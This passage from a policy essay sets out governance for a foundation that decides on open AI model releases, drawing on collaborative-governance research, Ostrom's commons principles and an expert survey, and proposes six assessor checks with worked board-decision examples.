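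**Seats for users and researchers.** A hospital that runs the model or a researcher who studies its failures may notice things that companies and ministries miss. The foundation would have to pay these members for their time, because a small charity, unlike a company, cannot send salaried staff. Adding members also slows decisions and leads to disputes over who speaks for users. Researchers may also have ties to industry. *Preventing Regulatory Capture* describes how an industry can reward scholars who favour its view and so influence the regulators who rely on them. Another of Wei and colleagues' interviewees once asked a small circle of researchers, all critical of corporate influence, how many had been affiliated with the AI company DeepMind, and a large share had. Candidates should therefore declare their funding, past employers and any free computing time they have received.

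A foundation could let companies pay for technical support and a place on working groups, but not for a vote on releases. If four companies would each pay €1 million a year for membership with a vote and €400,000 without one, the foundation would lose €2.4 million a year, and public members would have to replace that money or do without it. A softer rule would let companies vote but cap their combined share of votes. It should count related companies as one. The July letter lists Microsoft separately from its subsidiary GitHub, and IBM separately from its subsidiary Red Hat. With one vote per member, those two corporate groups would have four votes.

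Like the cap on state funding suggested earlier, the limit should cover computing time that a company lends. The foundation can require lenders to put their computing time into a common pool and leave it there until testing and any retraining are finished. Some will lend less on those terms, so the foundation should set aside enough money to rent computing time for its final tests.

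## Checking whether shared governance works

A foundation can adopt all these safeguards and still make release decisions that its public members don't influence. To check for this, an assessor has to compare the rules with what people did. Research on shared governance suggests where to look, although most of it comes from outside AI and few studies measured results.

### What 137 cases of collaboration have in common

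*Collaborative Governance in Theory and Practice* (Ansell and Gash, 2008) reviewed 137 cases in which public agencies and outside groups made decisions together, on subjects such as water management, schools and policing. It included only formal forums that a public agency had started, that aimed for consensus, and that gave outsiders a direct part in the decision. This ruled out surveys and focus groups, though an advisory committee could qualify if its advice was closely linked to the outcome.

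Ansell and Gash had planned to code the cases and analyse them statistically, but the case studies used different words for similar things and often lacked information needed for the coding. So they built a model from a few leading studies, tested it on a random batch of the remaining cases, revised it, and repeated this with further batches. They did four rounds in all, and the last one settled their own disagreements about the model.

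The model starts with the balance of power. If some participants lack the staff, money or knowledge to take part properly, stronger ones can manipulate the process. In Ontario, companies undermined joint policymaking on job training because they could reach senior officials through informal channels. Ansell and Gash conclude that collaboration between unequal parties needs a deliberate effort to strengthen the weaker ones.

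People also lose interest in taking part if they think their input won't affect decisions, or if they can get what they want elsewhere. In a Nevada dispute over a protected tortoise, the two sides began to collaborate successfully after a court refused to cancel the animal's emergency protection, because nobody could then hope to win in court instead. Similarly, a developer that can publish its weights without the foundation has less reason to take part. The foundation should therefore get a written promise that the developer will not publish the model elsewhere while the board is deciding.

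Past conflict makes collaboration harder because it leaves little trust, but even bitter opponents can work together if they depend on each other. If the parties distrust each other but have roughly equal power, a neutral mediator may be enough to lead them. If power is unequal, a respected participant is more likely to succeed as leader, because someone has to help the weaker side and a mediator who does so may stop looking neutral.

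Small early results, such as a joint investigation of the facts, build trust. Members of a new foundation could test an already public model together before they have to decide whether to release one of their own. Ansell and Gash advise parties with a very hostile history not to start collaborating unless they foresee such early results.

They also think collaboration suits parties that must keep working together, because people are less tempted to manipulate partners they will need again. This applies only partly to a model release. Once the weights are out, the developer may have no further use for the foundation, so the foundation should agree on duties that continue for several years, such as reporting newly found flaws.

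The review covered only studies in English, so American cases are overrepresented, and many cases concern natural resources. Ansell and Gash concentrated on findings that came up often, so they may have missed rarer ones. More importantly, few of the studies measured whether the resulting policies were any good. Most assessed whether people negotiated in good faith, reached agreement or liked the process. Those measures can miss a bad decision, since every member of a foundation's board could be satisfied with a release that turns out to be a serious mistake. The review therefore cannot show that collaboration works better than leaving the decision to an agency.

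*Understanding Collaboration*, an article introducing the free Collaborative Governance Case Database, describes the challenge as moving from theories based on a few cases to systematic tests on many. According to the database's website, Ansell and four colleagues used the database to study which partners a collaboration should include. They found that pre-existing conditions for inclusion made a difference.

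### Ostrom's principles and what is scarce about a model

Another body of research covers shared resources. Suppose ten herders use the same pasture. An extra cow earns its owner €10 but costs the group €20 in lost grass, or €2 each. The owner gains €8, so every herder keeps adding cows, even though each extra cow leaves the group €10 worse off. In 1968 the ecologist Garrett Hardin argued that shared resources are ruined this way unless someone owns them or the state controls them.

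The political scientist Elinor Ostrom showed that Hardin had described land that anyone could use without rules. Communities often decide who may use a fishery, forest or irrigation system and on what terms, and some of these arrangements have lasted for centuries. In 1990 Ostrom published eight principles that long-lasting arrangements tend to share. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) uses them to classify ways of sharing AI resources. The last column of the table below suggests how a model foundation could apply each principle.

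| Principle | Meaning | Example in a model foundation |
|---|---|---|
| Clear boundaries | Everyone knows what the group shares and who may use it | A list of the people and sites with access to unreleased weights |
| Fitting rules | Rules suit local conditions, and what members take is related to what they contribute | Members earn computing time by contributing money, staff or data |
| Collective choice | Most people affected by the rules can help change them | Users can propose changes to the release criteria |
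| Monitoring | Monitors are users themselves or answer to them | Members appoint the testers and see their reports |
| Graduated sanctions | Penalties increase with the seriousness of the offence | A reminder for a late payment, less computing time for repeated ones, and loss of access for leaking weights |
| Conflict resolution | Members can settle disputes quickly and cheaply | A mediator hears complaints within two weeks |
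| Right to organise | Outside authorities let the group make its own rules | The law recognises the foundation and its by-laws |
| Nested groups | Smaller groups handle some matters within a larger system | Language teams choose their data, while the board decides on releases |

Garrido-Merchán argues that open weights are necessary but not sufficient for a commons, a resource that a community governs together. If one company still controls the training data and computing power, others can use and adapt its model but can't produce the next one or influence how the company makes it. Garrido-Merchán divides AI into five layers: data, computing, models, energy, and the knowledge and tests used to judge progress. A group that shares only one layer is fragile, Garrido-Merchán argues, because someone else can close off the others.

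The paper also rates how well existing institutions apply each principle to each layer. Graduated sanctions is the lowest-rated principle, and energy is the lowest-rated layer. Garrido-Merchán calls the ratings "a map, not a measurement", and they are one researcher's judgement. For instance, the paper rates BLOOM as strong on collective choice and presents it as a durable combination of layers, although Hugging Face had the final say and the project has ended. The classification can help a foundation find gaps in its rules, but it doesn't show that filling them would make the foundation last.

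A more basic problem with the comparison to pastures is that copying a model does not use it up, however many ministries download the weights. Garrido-Merchán recognises this and points to the work and equipment that support the model, which are limited. An hour of computing time spent on training cannot be spent on testing. Maintenance takes staff time, which people who use the model for free have little reason to pay for.

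Trust and secret test questions can also run out. If a foundation hides one bad test result and people find out, they will doubt its assurances about every other model, and all its members will suffer. Once test questions leak into training data, a model may have learned the answers before the test, and somebody has to write new questions.

Ostrom's principles suit these scarce resources well, along with weights the foundation has not yet released. They are much less useful once the weights are published, because boundaries and sanctions work only if the group can exclude people. Another difference is that herders who overgraze a pasture damage their own livelihood, whereas someone who uses a model to attack a hospital harms people who may never have used it. A community could therefore satisfy its users, meet all of Ostrom's standards and still release a model that endangers outsiders.

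### What experts think about AI as a public good

More direct evidence comes from *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods*, a July 2026 study that the Asian Development Bank commissioned from the United Nations University. Digital public goods are the kind of shared open resource described earlier. Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues (2026) interviewed 21 experts from governments, UN agencies, companies, universities and civil society. In January and February 2026, they surveyed 37 experts recruited by email and through professional networks.

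The interviewees broadly agreed that several levels of government should share the work, but not on where to start. Those from developing countries tended to want common rules led by the UN, which would save them the cost of writing their own. Those from developed countries preferred to begin with local experiments and build international standards from the results. If a foundation has members from both groups, they may therefore expect different things from it.

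In the survey, the experts rated how important various actors and processes are to governing these systems, on a scale from 1 to 5. Stinckwich and colleagues then calculated the correlation between the ratings of each pair of items and drew the results as a network, with strongly correlated items closer together and joined by thicker lines. Citizen representation was in the middle, linked to all the other actors and processes. The researchers concluded that citizen involvement is central to keeping AI systems safe and responsive to public needs.

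The correlations cannot support that conclusion. They show that experts who rated citizen representation highly also tended to rate the other items highly. Some people give high marks to everything, which alone would produce such correlations. The survey also measured opinions, so it offers no evidence that citizens improved any decision.

A central position doesn't mean that the experts considered an item the most important. If all 37 had given citizen representation a 5, its ratings would not have varied, so no correlation could have been calculated and the item would have had no links, even though everybody thought it essential.

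The small sample adds to the uncertainty: with 37 people, a measured correlation of 0.4 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.09 to 0.64, so the true correlation could be anything from negligible to strong. The study also found that experts who rated "open-source" as more important to a digital public good tended to rate public benefit as less important. Stinckwich and colleagues interpret this as a tension between openness and safe, beneficial results. This finding calls for the same caution, because the average ratings were 4.38 and 4.59. Most experts valued both, and when most answers are 4 or 5, a few people's answers can produce this pattern.

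There is still good reason to involve citizens, because a release can harm people who neither use the model nor belong to the foundation. A foundation could gather better evidence by asking a citizen panel about some releases and recording whether the panel raised anything the board had missed.

The study's practical warnings are more useful. Experts at the June 2025 workshop that helped launch the research worried that a single "rubber-stamp" approval would create false trust in a system that keeps changing. Some interviewees feared that people would use shared systems without helping to maintain them. Stinckwich and colleagues recommend publishing who is responsible for what and making further funding depend on regular reports of results. An assessor should likewise examine a foundation every year, not only when a government joins.

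### Six checks for an assessor

These checks are based on the research and rely on things an outsider can observe. The specific measures are suggestions that nobody has yet tested on a model foundation.

| Check | What to measure | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Clear mandate | Whether board members, asked separately, agree on who can stop a release | They name different people or bodies |
| Enough public expertise | The share of decisions for which public members had test results from their own staff or a tester they chose | All their technical evidence comes from the developer |
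| Real influence | How often advice changed a test, a condition, a date or the decision itself | Final decisions always match the first drafts |
| Published reasons | The share of decisions with public reasons that answer each main objection | The reasons leave out the strongest objection |
| Balanced funding | Whether the foundation could finish its current tests if its largest funder left | It would have to stop testing or release early |
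| Workable exit | How long a member needs to leave, and whether its services would keep running | Members who strongly disagree stay because leaving would disrupt their services |

The first check compares people's answers because a clear by-law is of little use if nobody understands it. In the Ontario case that Ansell and Gash cite, it was unclear whether state officials were supposed to direct the other participants, tell them which results would be acceptable, or lead the planning. If three members of a nine-person board think the technical committee can stop a release and the other six think only the board can, they will probably discover the disagreement only when they have to decide whether to stop one.

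Public members should choose the tester and have someone who can question the results, but they do not need to employ every expert themselves. Stinckwich and colleagues recommend that governments with little capacity get support for national or regional evaluation centres and train their procurement staff. The assessor should look at the skills each decision required, because a foundation could pass this check for a translation model and fail it for a model that writes exploits.

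Evaluators need to check separately whether governments influence a board's decisions and whether the board publishes its reasons, because a board can write thoughtful replies to advice it never intended to follow, or give in to a powerful government without explaining why.

An assessor can learn more about a foundation's funding by working out what would happen without its largest donor than by looking at that donor's share. Suppose a foundation has a budget of €10 million, 40% of it from one government, and needs €7 million to pay its staff and finish testing. If that government withdrew, the foundation would have €6 million and could not complete the tests. If it needed only €5 million, it could complete them, even though the government's share would still be 40%. The assessor should include borrowed computing time in this calculation.

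If leaving the foundation is too hard, a ministry may stay and lend its name to decisions it opposes. But Ansell and Gash found that people cooperate less when they have attractive alternatives, so members who can leave overnight may threaten to do so whenever they lose a vote. A reasonable arrangement would let a ministry leave within a few months and keep using the models the foundation has already published, but require it to pay its share of any testing under way.

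The assessor should not add the six results into one score. A foundation with excellent by-laws, balanced funding and no public expertise would get a respectable total, but its public members would still depend on the developer to tell them whether a model was dangerous.

None of the six checks measures whether the board's decisions were right. To measure that, the board needs to write down what it expects before each release, such as "attackers will gain little because two other open models are equally capable", and compare the prediction with later incident reports. It should also review the models it withheld. If another developer published an equivalent model and nothing bad happened, the board may have been too cautious.

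Evidence about whether releases are safe builds up slowly, because serious harm is rare and hard to trace. If a foundation has released 12 models without a serious incident, the true risk could still be as high as 22% per release, because at that level of risk the chance of 12 releases without an incident is about 5% (0.78<sup>12</sup>). A good record over 12 releases is therefore weak evidence that the thirteenth will be safe, particularly if that model is much more capable than the earlier ones.

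### Three records of twelve decisions

Suppose three foundations have each made 12 release decisions, and their government members gave advice every time. Foundation A followed the advice in all 12 cases and Foundation B in none. Foundation C followed it in 7 and published its reasons for all 12 decisions, including the 5 in which it rejected the advice.

The number of times a board followed advice does not show how often the advice made a difference, because the board may have agreed with it already. Each board could solve this by recording a provisional view before it reads the advice. The invented records might then look like this:

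| | Foundation A | Foundation B | Foundation C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board already agreed with the advice | 11 | 0 | 3 |
| Board changed its view to match the advice | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Board kept its view and rejected the advice | 0 | 12 | 5 |

Governments' advice changed only one decision at Foundation A, although the foundation looks as though they control it. The members may judge models in the same way. If 10 of the 12 models were so weak that any sensible board would have published them, only the other two decisions could help show whether the governments have control, and agreement in two cases is no reason for suspicion.

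Less innocently, officials may also have settled the matter with the chair before the board recorded its view, or they may wait to see what the board wants and then recommend it. The assessor should ask for early drafts, the dates of informal meetings, and an account of the one case in which the board changed its mind. If the board changed its mind only because the governments had asked, it made the same mistake as ICANN's board did over .amazon.

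Foundation B appears to ignore its governments and may well do so, but their advice may also have arrived after the board had to decide, or contained no evidence. Officials might also recommend withholding every model so that nobody can blame them later. The assessor should check when the advice arrived, what evidence it cited and whether later events supported it. If governments warned that three models would help attackers break into hospitals, and attackers then used those models to do so, the board was wrong to dismiss the warnings. If none of the 12 warnings came true, the board may have been right each time, and the governments should reconsider whether to keep giving advice.

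A simple count can also miss compromises. If governments asked for a 90-day delay and the board agreed to 45 days and an extra test, an assessor might record the advice as rejected even though it had a substantial effect. Two people should classify the decisions separately and discuss any they classify differently.

Foundation C has the most reassuring record, but the assessor still needs to know which decisions changed. The board and the governments initially disagreed nine times. The board changed its view in four of those cases and explained its decision in the other five. Suppose the board published all 12 models. It had planned to withhold four of them until the governments persuaded it to publish, and it published another five after the governments had asked it to withhold them. The governments would then have influenced four decisions without ever preventing a release.

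The governments would then have had influence only when they wanted a release. The assessor should reread the reasons for those five decisions and ask what evidence would have led the board to withhold a model. The assessor should also check whether a grant condition, an announced launch date or a company's computing time had made withholding impractical before the governments gave their advice.
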